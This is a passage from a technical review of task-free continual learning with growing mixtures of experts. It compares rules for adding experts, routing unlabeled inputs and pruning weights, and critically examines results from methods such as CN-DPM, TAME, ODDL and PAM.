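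The densities dominate this calculation. Doubling the expert's count adds only 0.7 to its total, and the class probabilities matter little more. Lee and colleagues noticed that the classifier had little influence and added a temperature setting to increase it. With an $\alpha$ of $e^{-400}$, the prior alone would almost never produce a second group. On images, CN-DPM's Bayesian rule therefore works much like a likelihood threshold set by the designer.

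A single example is not enough to train a network, so CN-DPM stores new examples in a short-term memory, which held 500 images in the Split-MNIST classification tests. When the memory is full, the stream pauses for what Lee and colleagues call the sleep phase. A new expert trains on the stored examples for many passes until it converges, then joins the others, and the memory is emptied. The new expert then keeps learning from the examples assigned to it. This procedure assumes that all the stored examples belong to one group, which is reasonable when neighbouring examples come from the same task. If two new tasks alternated, the same expert would be trained on both.

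Lee and colleagues varied the concentration parameter on Split-MNIST, which has five tasks:

| log α | Mean number of experts | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −600 | 3.2 | 54.0% | 362,000 |
| −400 | 5.0 | 93.2% | 524,000 |
| 80 | 14.4 | 93.5% | 1,440,000 |

Accuracy fell sharply when there were too few experts, whereas extra experts mainly used more memory. A larger $\alpha$ is therefore the safer choice when the best value is uncertain, at least on data like these.

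Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that the model would create five experts for the five tasks, which makes the exact match less impressive. They also tuned the model to create two, five and 20 experts on the other classification streams, again one per task. The learner received no task labels, but knowledge of the tasks still entered through the choice of $\alpha$. Lee and colleagues argue that a designer could tune $\alpha$ on handwritten letters from a to m and keep it for n to z, if the later tasks differ from one another about as much as the earlier ones. That is plausible for an alphabet, but there is no guarantee of it in an open-ended stream.

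With a suitable $\alpha$, CN-DPM assigned data to experts very well. In a separate test with four passes per task, it scored 93.70% when it inferred the right expert during training and 93.81% when the task labels determined it. A better rule for creating experts could therefore have improved the Split-MNIST score very little.

### Distance from what the experts learned

Fei Ye and Adrian Bors of the University of York built several growing models that compare recent data, held in a buffer, with the knowledge of each frozen expert. Their *Task-Free Continual Learning via Online Discrepancy Distance Learning* (2022) introduced ODDL, which starts from the discrepancy distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

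$$d(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h'} \Big| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),h'(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),h'(x))\big] \Big|$$

The classifiers $h$ and $h'$ can be any that the network could represent, and $\ell$ measures how much their outputs differ. The distance is large if some pair of classifiers disagrees much more on one distribution than on the other. Ye and Bors bounded the error on all past data using the error on the buffer plus this distance between the past data and the buffer. The bound therefore allows more forgetting as the buffer becomes less like the past data.

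No algorithm can search every pair of classifiers, so for each old expert ODDL compares only that expert's frozen classifier with the classifier of an "evaluator", an expert still training on the buffer. The old data are gone, so the old expert's VAE generates images to replace them. ODDL measures how much the two classifiers disagree on the generated images and on the buffer, and uses the difference as the estimated distance. If the average disagreement is 0.2 on the generated images and 1.6 on the buffer, for example, the distance is 1.4. When the smallest distance to any old expert reaches a threshold, ODDL freezes the evaluator as a new expert, empties the buffer and starts another evaluator. The threshold was 1.2 for Split MINI-ImageNet, a stream of photographs, and 1.5 for Permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of the digits in its own way.

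One pair of classifiers gives only a lower bound on the true distance. If the frozen classifier recognises only 0s and 1s and the evaluator only 2s and 3s, they disagree on every image in both sets. Their disagreement rates on the two sets therefore don't differ, even though the sets share no digits. ODDL can avoid this only if the evaluator still tends to agree with the frozen classifier on the old data, for example because it trained on some of them.

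Other versions replace the distance with a simpler test. *Dynamic Scalable Self-Attention Ensemble for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Ye and Bors, 2023) gives each expert an autoencoder and adds an expert when the best of the old autoencoders reconstructs the buffer poorly. *Self-Evolved Dynamic Expansion Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (SEDEM; Ye and Bors, 2023) calculates the share of buffer images on which the current expert and each frozen expert predict the same label. If the highest share is at or below a threshold, the current expert has learned something different from all its predecessors, so SEDEM freezes it and starts another. This test is attractive because it measures whether the old experts already give the same answers, and it needs no generated images.

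The trigger in *Learning an Evolved Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (2022) is harder to justify. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures statistical dependence between paired variables. Ye and Bors applied it to codes of generated images and codes of buffer images but did not explain how to pair them. If the codes were paired at random, the score would be near zero whether or not the two sets resembled each other. The paper's formula also implies that a higher threshold produces fewer experts, but in its experiment a higher threshold produced more. The SEDEM and self-attention papers contain similar contradictions, so anyone reproducing these models should check the direction of the thresholds in the code.

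The size of the buffer also affects how many experts these systems create. The evolved mixture checks for expansion only when its buffer is full, and empties the buffer after each expansion. On Split-CIFAR-100 the buffer held 5,000 images, twice the size of a task, and the whole stream had 50,000. The model could therefore expand at most ten times during the 20 tasks, whatever its threshold. ODDL ended with seven experts on the same benchmark, seven on Split-MNIST and nine on Split-CIFAR-10. The last two have only five tasks each, so ODDL's experts evidently do not correspond one-to-one with tasks.

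No method was best on every benchmark. ODDL reached 51.48% on Split-CIFAR-10 and 26.20% on Split-CIFAR-100, while the better version of the evolved mixture reached 58.81% and 22.33%. The earlier CN-DPM scored 45.21% and 20.10%. The methods differ in their experts and buffers as well as their rules for creating experts, so it is hard to tell from these scores how much the rule contributed.

### What the different signals fail to detect

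Slow drift is the hardest case for TAME because the expert whose loss it monitors keeps learning. Suppose drift adds 0.01 to the loss with each new batch, while each training step removes a quarter of the loss above its original level of 0.10. The loss then settles at 0.14, below the threshold of 0.16, so TAME never detects the drift, however far the data move. Meanwhile, the expert overwrites what it knew. If the small increases simply add up, a frozen copy of the same expert would have a loss of about 1.1 after 100 batches, far above the threshold. CN-DPM has a similar weakness, since an expert that accepts slightly unusual examples trains on them and then assigns a higher density to the next ones. Comparing the data with frozen experts, as Ye and Bors do, lets the measured drift accumulate until it triggers the rule for adding an expert.

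A gradual change in the mixture of tasks is a different problem, and it helps to judge each example separately. When Lee and colleagues blurred the boundaries between tasks in Split-MNIST, each image still clearly showed one digit, and CN-DPM scored 93.22%, within a hundredth of a point of its score without blurring. TAME sends a whole batch to one expert. If a fifth of each batch comes from the new task and the losses are those in the earlier example, the running average crosses the threshold at the fourth batch, and the new expert starts on batches that are four-fifths old data.

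Rules that train the current expert on everything in the buffer also work less well on mixed data. When Ye and Bors randomly swapped images between tasks, their self-attention ensemble scored 89.72% on Split-MNIST, compared with 95.23% on the clean stream. GMED, a replay method with no experts, scored about 82.7% on both streams.

The next table compares how four rules should respond to further cases. The entries follow from how the rules work, because few experiments have isolated these cases.

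| Signal | Data drift slowly | Same images, new labels | Images look different, old answers remain correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the active expert (TAME) | often undetected | detected | no new expert |
| Likelihood under each expert (CN-DPM) | often undetected | weak signal | new expert likely |
| Reconstruction by frozen experts | detected once the drift accumulates | undetected | new expert likely |
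| Agreement with frozen experts (SEDEM) | detected once the answers change | detected | no new expert |

A new task that looks like an old one can therefore be easy or impossible to detect, depending on whether the rule uses the labels. Images of 7s resemble images of 1s, so an autoencoder trained on 1s may reconstruct them well, but a classifier that has never learned the label "7" will have a high loss. Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR favour loss-based rules because every task brings new classes. The last column is equally important for memory, because a new expert only adds parameters if, for example, a camera produces darker images that the existing expert still classifies correctly.

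### What recent systems do

Loss-based triggers are still in use. Online-LoRA, which the review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) lists as a task-free method for vision transformers, monitors the loss in real time. When the loss plateaus, it freezes its current LoRA adapter and starts a new one. A plateau shows that training has settled, but not that the data have changed.

*LargeMonitor* takes the detector out of the learner altogether. The paper's objection to most earlier signals is that they depend on a network that keeps changing, so their thresholds may need retuning for each dataset. LargeMonitor passes every batch through a frozen pre-trained vision model and calculates a similarity $C_t$ between the batch's features and those of a few hundred recent images. It then adds up the evidence of a decline:

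$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + (\tilde\mu - C_t) - \kappa_d\,\tilde\sigma\big)$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ is the recent median similarity, $\tilde\sigma$ measures its normal variation, and $\kappa_d = 0.5$ controls how much of a decline the detector ignores. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a multiple of $\tilde\sigma$. With a median of 0.80, a variation of 0.02 and a multiple of five, the alarm level is 0.10. A batch with a similarity of 0.75 adds 0.04 to $S_t$, so it takes three such batches in a row to raise the alarm.

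The frozen features don't fully solve slow drift, because the reference images are recent ones and drift along with the data. When tasks had clearly different classes, a vision model with 21 million parameters detected the changes without error. On CORe50, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, only a model with 6.7 billion parameters did so.

Once it detects a change, LargeMonitor uses a multimodal language model to classify the change as new classes, a new visual domain, corrupted images or a false alarm. This is an advance over the older rules, since a faulty camera should not lead to a new expert. The paper suggests adding a LoRA adapter for new classes, but its experiments used the alarms mainly to adjust how intensively an existing method, MVP, trained. The benefit was modest. Without stored examples, MVP's average accuracy over the CIFAR-100 stream rose from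 68.18% to 69.86%, while its final accuracy fell from 64.70% to 63.06%.

Other systems decide layer by layer whether to expand. *CLARE* (2026), a method for robot-control models, attaches a discriminator to each adapter to measure how unusual the incoming features are. A layer gets a new adapter only if all its discriminators give scores above a threshold, such as 2.5 standard deviations. If no layer qualifies, CLARE adds an adapter to the shallowest one, so each new task receives at least one. *DIMoE-Adapters* (2026) uses the instability of the experts' gradients instead. When it learned a set of flower photographs, two of the plotted layers crossed the threshold at step 200 and gained experts, while a third reused its existing ones. SEMA, which also adds adapters to a frozen vision model, uses its own novelty test. Ye and Bors moved some of the growth to the stored data in *Online Task-Free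 Continual Learning via Dynamic Expansionable Memory Distribution* (2025), which expands a set of memory distributions as new data arrive.

The simplest alternative is to add experts at regular intervals without testing whether the data have changed, as *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts* (2025) does. On a synthetic stream, versions that added two or four experts at a time kept almost all their initial training accuracy, while the accuracy of a network that had its full capacity from the start declined steadily. The experiment measured whether the networks could keep learning, not how much they remembered.

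*FlyPrompt* (2026) adds a new expert for each session of its benchmark, although the sessions have overlapping classes and no clear boundaries. *FlyPrompt* argues that the session labels are only a convenience, since starting an expert after a fixed number of examples would have the same effect. CN-DPM's results make this more plausible, because its accuracy did not suffer when it had nearly three times as many experts as tasks.

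A learner that adds experts on a fixed schedule adds unnecessary ones when old data return. When Lee and colleagues ran through the whole Split-MNIST sequence ten times, CN-DPM's parameter count rose from 524,000 to 616,000, which corresponds to about one extra expert. With a fixed schedule, ten passes would have produced ten times as many experts as one pass.

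## How is the right expert chosen when an input carries no label?

Freezing an expert preserves its answers but not the weight that the router gives it. Both affect the probability of a class $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\; p(k \mid x)$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the router's weight for expert $k$. If each class belongs to only one task, only one expert can recognise the true class, and the sum reduces to that expert's probability for the class times the router's weight for that expert. Forgetting can then disappear from the expert's prediction but return through the router's weight.

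### Why a router forgets too

A router is a classifier whose classes are the experts. While a system learns its third task, the correct class for every training example is expert 3. With softmax weights $g_k$ and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the router's score for expert $k$ is $g_k - 1$ if $k$ is 3 and $g_k$ otherwise. Each gradient descent step therefore raises the score of expert 3 and lowers all the others. A router that sends everything to expert 3 has a loss of zero, because the training data include no examples from earlier tasks. Lee and colleagues concluded that a single gate network could not work in continual learning.

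Zheng, Mao and Ho (2026) measured this effect in *Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts*. Their system recognises 27 human activities from disturbances in WiFi signals, and it learned four rooms one after another. Each room had its own specialist network, frozen after training, and one router chose among them. Without stored data, the router chose correctly for 25.00% of the inputs after the fourth room, the same score it would get by sending every input to the last specialist. Keeping 1% of the old data to train the router raised its accuracy to 91.86%; with 5% it reached 98.05%, and with 25% it reached 99.32%.

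Combining the specialists' outputs was more accurate there than choosing one specialist with a nearly perfect router. The full system recognised 81.66% of activities, while a version that ran all four specialists and combined their outputs reached 87.69%, with four times the computation. Misrouting 2% of inputs can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, so if the routing accuracy holds on the same test data, the combination would also have beaten a perfect router. All four specialists recognise the same 27 activities, so combining their outputs can correct individual errors, but this doesn't work for experts that cover different classes.

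### Picking the most confident expert

The simplest way to avoid training a router is to run every expert and take the most confident one's answer. In *Expert Gate*, Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars (2016) tried this with six experts, each trained on one of indoor scenes, birds, flowers, cars, aircraft and human actions. Average accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 67.3% for their proposed gate. On human actions, it was 8.2%, compared with 49.5% for the gate. Nothing in an expert's training on birds alone makes it less certain about a photograph of a person, and networks often give confident answers to images unlike anything in their training data.

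*Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023) repairs this rule by running each expert on several altered copies of the image and averaging its predictions. An expert should classify the copies of a familiar image consistently but give conflicting answers for an unfamiliar one. Suppose the wrong expert gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for one copy and "dog" 0.99 for another. Its average is an even split, with an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.69. If the right expert gives its class 0.9 every time, its entropy is 0.33, so the system selects it even though it was less confident on each copy. In the paper's ablation tests, using altered copies significantly improved task prediction.

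Softmax also discards information. Raw scores of 9 and 5 for two classes give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 1, although the higher scores may mean that the expert knows this kind of image. HyperNet, an earlier method, picks the task with the lowest entropy. When Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) instead took the highest raw score across all tasks in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, HyperNet's accuracy on Split-CIFAR-10 rose from 49.3% to 53.4%.

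### One autoencoder per task

Expert Gate separates the choice of expert from the experts' own answers. For each task, Aljundi and colleagues train an autoencoder whose hidden layer has only 100 units, so it can capture little beyond the variation found in its own task. Its input is not the image itself but the features that AlexNet, a pre-trained vision network, extracts from it. At test time every autoencoder reconstructs these features, and the errors $e_k$ become weights:

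$$p_k = \frac{\exp(-e_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-e_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 2, so errors of 10 and 12 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The system then loads only the expert with the highest weight. The errors must be on the same scale, so Aljundi and colleagues standardise all inputs with ImageNet's statistics instead of each task's own.

Each autoencoder trains on one task and then stays fixed, so later training cannot change its errors. With six tasks, the gate chose the right expert for 97.6% of test images, compared with 97.8% for a classifier trained on the data of all six tasks together. Trained only on stored samples, that classifier needed about 2,000 per task, between a third and a half of the data, to approach the gate's accuracy. The WiFi router needed far fewer samples, probably because the four rooms are easier to tell apart.

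Many of the gate's remaining errors are understandable, such as sending a scene with people in it to the expert on human actions. So Aljundi and colleagues also let the gate activate every expert with a weight above 0.1. This sent 3.7% of the images to more than one expert and raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.2%. But they counted only the answer from the expert for the image's own task, so the 68.2% doesn't reflect the difficulty of choosing between conflicting answers.

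During training, the autoencoders also measure how closely a new task resembles an old one. The relatedness is $1 - (E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}})/E_{\text{new}}$, where $E_{\text{new}}$ and $E_{\text{old}}$ are the errors of the new and old autoencoders on the new data. For example, if the new autoencoder's error is 1.0 and the old one's is 1.1, the relatedness is 0.9. The new expert starts from the most closely related old one. If the relatedness is above 0.85, training also encourages the new expert to keep reproducing the old expert's outputs. This helped on related tasks but did harm on unrelated ones.

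The six image tasks were an easy test of routing because they came from separate datasets on different subjects, and telling a car from a flower is much easier than telling one model of car from another. On Split-MNIST, where every task consists of handwritten digits, Kim and colleagues report an overall accuracy of only 43.2% for Expert Gate. A low reconstruction error shows that an autoencoder can rebuild an image, which is weak evidence that the image belongs to that autoencoder's task.

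### A density model for each expert

CN-DPM, which uses the densities of its variational autoencoders to decide when to add an expert, uses them again to choose one. Lee and colleagues obtain the weights from Bayes' rule:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{N_k\; p(x; \phi_k^G)}{\sum_j N_j\; p(x; \phi_j^G)}$$

As before, $N_k$ is the expert's example count and $p(x; \phi_k^G)$ is its density for the image. No part of this gate has to train on all tasks at once. If two experts have equal example counts and give an image log densities of −350 and −353, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05.

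The weights are very sensitive to errors in the densities. A mistake of 1% in a log density of −1,000 changes the density itself by a factor of about 22,000, enough to reverse most choices. On handwritten digits, the gate still worked well. It also did well on a stream that moved from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, where CN-DPM scored 94.46% and an ordinary network trained once on the shuffled data scored 95.24%. Photographs of different objects were much harder, as Lee and colleagues showed by measuring the experts and the gate separately:

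| Measure | Split-CIFAR-10 | Split-CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, given the right task, just after learning it | 88.20% | 55.42% |
| Experts, given the right task, at the end | 88.20% | 55.24% |
| Gating accuracy | 48.18% | 31.14% |
| Gating accuracy by chance | 20% | 5% |
| Experts at the end × gating accuracy | 42.5% | 17.2% |
| Whole system | 45.21% | 20.10% |

The experts forgot almost nothing. With a perfect gate, the system would have scored about 88% and 55%, so choosing the wrong expert lowered the scores by 43 and 35 points. The experts were also weak on Split-CIFAR-100, where they picked the right class out of five only 55% of the time after a single pass over the data.

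The whole system's accuracy was slightly higher than the product of the gate's and the experts' accuracies. The product would be exact only if the gate's errors and the experts' errors were unrelated, but a clear, typical photograph is probably easier both to route and to classify. For this to explain the whole difference, the experts would need an accuracy of 93.8% on correctly routed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 88.2% on all images, and 64.5% compared with 55.2% for CIFAR-100. Both are plausible. The weighted sum may also help a little. If the wrong expert has a weight of 0.55 but splits its prediction evenly between two classes, each class gets 0.275. The right expert, with a weight of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.95, gives the correct class 0.43, so the system chooses that class.

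More training didn't solve the problem. With ten passes over each CIFAR-10 task instead of one, CN-DPM rose from 45.21% to 46.98%, whereas an ordinary network trained on shuffled data rose from 62.79% to 83.19%. Lee and colleagues named expert selection as the main bottleneck. After one pass, CN-DPM also scored only slightly higher than a plain replay network with 1,000 stored images, which reached 44.00% on the same stream.

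### A selector trained on stored inputs

TAME, by Zhu and colleagues, adds an expert when its loss jumps and trains a separate selector network to choose among the experts. The selector trains on a stored mix of examples from the stream rather than on one task at a time. Each incoming example gets a random number, and the store keeps those with the highest numbers, up to a fixed limit, so every example has the same chance of remaining however long the stream becomes. Each stored example is labeled with the expert that was active when it arrived, and the selector learns to predict that label. At test time, the selector sends each input to one expert.

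| Stream | Examples stored for the selector | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST, 5 tasks | 2,500 | 98.63% |
| Permuted MNIST, 20 tasks | 5,000 | 87.32% |
| Split-CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 7,500 | 62.39% |

For CIFAR-100, the store held 15% of the training images. The selector chose the right expert about 62% of the time, and about 79% when each task consisted of similar classes, such as five kinds of flower. Grouping similar classes makes routing easier because the selector no longer has to separate a rose from a tulip. The flower expert, which was trained on both together, does that instead.

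CN-DPM's gating accuracy of 31% was also measured on tasks made of similar classes, so 79% is the closer comparison. Much of the difference may come from TAME's stored images and its selector, a pre-trained ResNet-18.

TAME's figures for CIFAR-100 are hard to reconcile. Each expert has outputs only for the five classes in its task, so an image sent to the wrong expert cannot receive the right class, and overall accuracy should never exceed the selector's. An overall accuracy of 62.39% with a selector at 62% would require experts that make almost no mistakes, even though Zhu and colleagues had pruned 98% of the experts' weights. In another experiment, with more stored images for retraining the pruned experts, overall accuracy was 64.41%, higher than the selector's.

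One possible explanation is that the main results used tasks made of similar classes. A selector and experts that were each right 79% of the time would then give 62.4%, but the paper describes the tasks as classes 0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on, which does not group them by similarity. Alternatively, the scoring may have compared only positions among the five outputs. A misrouted image would then count as correct by chance about one time in five, so experts with 88% accuracy would be enough to produce the published score, and the true class-incremental accuracy would be about 55%. Checking the code could resolve this, but until then 62.39% is a doubtful measure of how well the whole system works.

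Mistakes in the expert labels also affect the selector. If TAME creates two experts for the same kind of data, similar stored examples get different labels, and the selector cannot learn to separate them. This may not hurt prediction accuracy if both experts are good, but it would lower the measured gating accuracy.

### Holding a learned gate in place

A router can also keep learning from each new task if something limits how far it moves. Hihn and Braun (2021), in *Mixture-of-Variational-Experts for Continual Learning*, put a fixed number of experts in each layer of a network, with a gate that sends the layer's input to one of them. During task $t$ they add a penalty to the loss for each input:

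$$\beta_1 \sum_m p_t(m \mid x)\, \log \frac{p_t(m \mid x)}{p_{1:t-1}(m \mid x)}$$

The gate now gives expert $m$ the weight $p_t(m \mid x)$, which was $p_{1:t-1}(m \mid x)$ after the earlier tasks. If the old weights for two experts were 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta_1$ is 0.04 for moving to 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.51 for moving to 0.5 and 0.5. A similar penalty limits changes to the experts themselves, which are not frozen.

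Hihn and Braun presented their results as an answer to Lee and colleagues' claim that a single gate must forget. Their network scored 97.50% on Split-MNIST, compared with 86.15% for an ordinary network, 78.41% compared with 66.62% on Split-CIFAR-10, and 33.10% compared with 19.80% on CIFAR-100. All three tests were domain-incremental, so a wrong expert could still give the right answer. The results show that the network as a whole forgot less, but they are only indirect evidence that the gate kept choosing the same experts for old inputs.

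The penalty itself also has a weakness. Hihn and Braun calculate it on the current task's inputs because the old ones are no longer available. It preserves the gate's earlier response to new data, which protects old data only to the extent that the old and new data are similar. If they are similar, the penalty also pulls the new data toward the old experts, though a different expert might be better.

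Lee and colleagues' claim was too broad. The WiFi experiment showed that a router forgets when it trains on each task in turn without old data or any other protection, but that a small store of old inputs can prevent most of the loss if the domains are easy to tell apart.

### Why identifying the task is a form of novelty detection

Kim and colleagues turned the two-factor formula into a general result about class-incremental learning. For an example from task $k$ with true class $y$, taking the negative logarithm of each side gives

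$$\underbrace{-\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{overall loss}} = \underbrace{-\log p(y \mid x, k)}_{\text{within-task loss}} + \underbrace{-\log p(k \mid x)}_{\text{task-identification loss}}$$

If the right expert gives the true class 0.95 and the gate gives that expert 0.6, the losses are 0.05 and 0.51, and their sum is 0.56. The overall loss can therefore be low only if both parts are low. This applies to any classifier that assigns probabilities to all the classes, with or without separate experts, because adding up the probabilities of the classes in each task gives an implicit $p(k \mid x)$. It assumes that no class or input belongs to two tasks.

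Kim and colleagues also linked task identification to out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising inputs unlike the training data. In their analysis, each task has a detector that estimates the probability that an input belongs to it. They proved that a good task identifier provides a good detector for every task. They also proved that dividing each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs gives a task identifier whose loss approaches zero as the detectors' losses do.

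The guarantee weakens as tasks accumulate, and the right expert can become harder to choose even if all the experts are equally good at recognising their own data. Suppose the right detector outputs 0.95 and every other detector outputs 0.05. The right detector's share of the total is $0.95/(0.95 + 4 \times 0.05) = 0.83$ with five tasks, but only 0.50 with 20. It still has the highest output in this example, but each added detector is another that could wrongly give a high output.

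Kim and colleagues tested the theory with HAT and SupSup, two methods that protect each task's part of a shared network. Both forget almost nothing when given the task label. They replaced the usual training of each task's classifier with CSI, which learns to detect unfamiliar images by treating rotated copies of the training images as examples of them. The AUC in the table is the probability that a task's detector scores a random image from its own task higher than one from another task.

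| Stream and method | Accuracy within the right task | AUC | Class-incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks, HAT | 96.7% | 82.5% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks, HAT with CSI | 98.7% | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, HAT | 84.0% | 77.7% | 41.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, SupSup | 87.9% | 79.2% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks, SupSup with CSI | 93.0% | 86.8% | 65.1% |

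On CIFAR-10, accuracy within the right task rose by only two points while class-incremental accuracy rose by 25, so nearly all of the gain must have come from better task identification. On CIFAR-100, the classifiers also improved considerably. HAT with CSI and a small store of old examples averaged 67.9% over six streams, compared with 61.4% for DER, which runs all its extractors instead of identifying the task.

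Routing can still fail when the detectors have good AUCs, because AUC compares one detector's outputs on different images, whereas routing compares different detectors' outputs on the same image. A detector that gives higher scores to everything can have a perfect AUC and still be chosen for inputs from every other task. On CIFAR-100, LwF, a method that uses a single network, had an AUC of 88.30% and an accuracy of 45.26%. Rescaling its outputs reduced a bias toward later tasks, which raised the accuracy to 51.82% even though the AUC fell to 87.11%. Kim and colleagues used the small store in HAT's 67.9% for the same purpose, fitting a scale and an offset for each task's outputs. On a stream of 200 classes in five tasks, this raised the accuracy from 45.7% to 51.7%.

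The theorem describes what a finished system must achieve but gives no method for achieving it, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In a follow-up, *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) proved that the error can approach that of the best available classifier as the data grow, if the system does not forget old tasks and out-of-distribution detection is itself learnable. They also proved that learning each task perfectly on its own is not enough, because a system can still fail to tell the tasks apart. Their proof covers tasks with clear boundaries and excludes online streams in which the boundaries blur.

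### Comparing a task with the other tasks

If every test input comes from a task the system has learned, a router has an easier problem than ordinary out-of-distribution detection, which must allow for any possible input. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) calls the easier problem closed-world detection, in which the out-of-distribution inputs for one task are those from the classes of all the others. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses this to improve on Kim and colleagues' approach. It scores task $t$ by the ratio $p_t(x)/p_{t^c}(x)$, where $p_t$ is the density of that task's data and $p_{t^c}$ is the density of the data from all the other tasks.

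Their example shows why the density of one task can mislead. Suppose the data of task $t$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other data follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. An input of 0 probably belongs to another task, because the other data are ten times as dense there. An input of 1 almost certainly belongs to task $t$, because the other data are practically absent there. A detector that used only the density of task $t$ would rank these two inputs the wrong way round, since that density is highest at 0. Lin and colleagues proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test separates the two groups better than one based on the ratio of the two densities.

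This criticism applies less to CN-DPM than to gates that judge each task by itself. CN-DPM's formula already divides the density under one expert by the total under all of them, which ranks equally large tasks in the same order as the ratio does. Its poor routing on photographs must therefore come mainly from inaccurate densities. Lin and colleagues estimate the densities from a network's features, where distances between examples are more meaningful than in raw images. They need stored examples from each of the other tasks to estimate the density of those tasks, so their method, like TAME's selector, depends on keeping some old data.

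## Which experts and weights can be pruned, and at what cost?

To shrink, a growing system can remove individual weights from its experts, reuse the weights that earlier tasks don't need when it learns later ones, or remove or merge whole experts. The damage depends largely on when this happens. While a task's data are still available, the system can retrain after each cut and repair most of the damage. Once the data are gone, it needs stored examples or some substitute for them.

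### Removing weights inside an expert

TAME uses magnitude pruning: it sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. It removes 98% of each expert's weights and 50% of the selector's. So much pruning damages the experts, so TAME retrains them on a random sample of their old data, which it collects during the stream. Zhu and colleagues varied the size of this sample:

| Stored examples per task | Split-MNIST | Split-CIFAR-100 | Permuted MNIST |
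|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.80% | 56.12% | – |
| 100 | 98.20% | 57.86% | 62.55% |
| 200 | 98.22% | 62.39% | 69.95% |
| 1,000 | 98.63% | 64.41% | 79.93% |
| 6,000 | – | – | 87.32% |

Fifty images are enough to relearn the difference between two digits, but on Permuted MNIST, accuracy was still rising at 6,000 images per task, a tenth of the training set. The experts for both digit streams keep only about 1,230 weights each, so the difference probably arises because each Permuted MNIST task has ten classes of scrambled digits, while each task in the other stream has two classes of ordinary digits. The CIFAR-100 scores show a clear trend, but their level is doubtful because one exceeds the selector's own accuracy. The main tables include no unpruned experts, so the accuracy lost to pruning can't be calculated from them.

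TAME's published model sizes count only the weights left after pruning. For Permuted MNIST, 20 experts that each keep 2% of their 61,700 weights and a selector that keeps half of its 61,700 add up to 55,530, exactly the published figure. The algorithm prunes only after the whole stream has ended, so it would never prune on an endless stream. Before pruning, TAME holds all 20 experts at full size, about 1.23 million weights, or 22 times the published figure. On Split-CIFAR-100, the experts alone reach about 185 million weights, compared with a published total of 9.02 million.

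TAME could prune each expert as soon as the next one becomes active, much as DER removes surplus channels from an extractor before freezing it. But a TAME expert resumes training when its task returns, and after pruning it would have to learn with a fiftieth of its weights.

Scattered zeros also reduce memory by less than they reduce the parameter count, because the system must record which weights it kept. A CIFAR-100 expert keeps about 185,000 of its 9.23 million weights, and these kept weights take up 0.74 MB at four bytes each. A map with one bit per original weight would add 1.15 MB, although a compressed list of positions would be smaller. Removing whole channels avoids this overhead because it leaves an ordinary, narrower network.

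*Pruned Adaptation Modules* (Gok Yildirim, Yildirim and Vanschoren, 2026) removes channels early in training. Its method, PAM, freezes the first three stages of a pre-trained ResNet and gives each task its own copy of the last stage. After one pass over the task's data, PAM ranks the copy's channels by the sum of their absolute weights and removes those with the smallest sums until the copy reaches 96% sparsity. It trains the remaining channels for 24 more passes, then freezes them. PAM needs no stored examples, and only one module at a time is at full size.

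On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, PAM reached 88.5% final accuracy with a ResNet-18 and 15 million parameters, and 93.8% with a ResNet-152 and 56 million. EASE, which attaches adapters to a vision transformer, reached 86.0% with 110 million. PAM still grows linearly, by about 600,000 parameters per task, so the 20 modules make up about 12 million of the ResNet-18 version's 15 million parameters.

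The accuracy comparison has a serious flaw. PAM chooses the module with the highest average confidence over a whole batch of test images. A single module could hardly classify a batch that mixed all 20 tasks, so scores near 90% imply that each batch came from one task. This grouping makes it easier to choose the right module. Suppose the right module's confidence exceeds a wrong module's by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between images. The right module then has the higher confidence about 60% of the time for a single image, but about 96% of the time when confidence is averaged over 48 independent images, the size of PAM's training batches.

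PAM's advantage was largest on a dataset of 196 models of car, where it scored 77.2% with the ResNet-152 and the best adapter methods scored about 35%. Batching the images may explain much of this gap, because a single photograph of a car is hard to assign to a task. PAM's results therefore support early pruning, but they don't show how well it would work when images arrive one at a time.

### Giving freed weights to later tasks

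Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, used pruning to fit several tasks into one network of fixed size. PackNet works as follows:

1. It trains the network on the first task.
2. In every layer, it sets the 50% or 75% of the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero.
3. It retrains the surviving weights on the same task and then freezes them.
4. It trains the zeroed weights on the next task. The frozen weights take part in the computation but do not change.
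5. It prunes only the new task's weights, retrains the survivors, freezes them, and goes on to the next task.

In a filter with 25 weights, for example, pruning after the first task might keep 10 and free 15. Those 15 are then trained on the second task, and pruning again keeps 10 and leaves 5 for the third.

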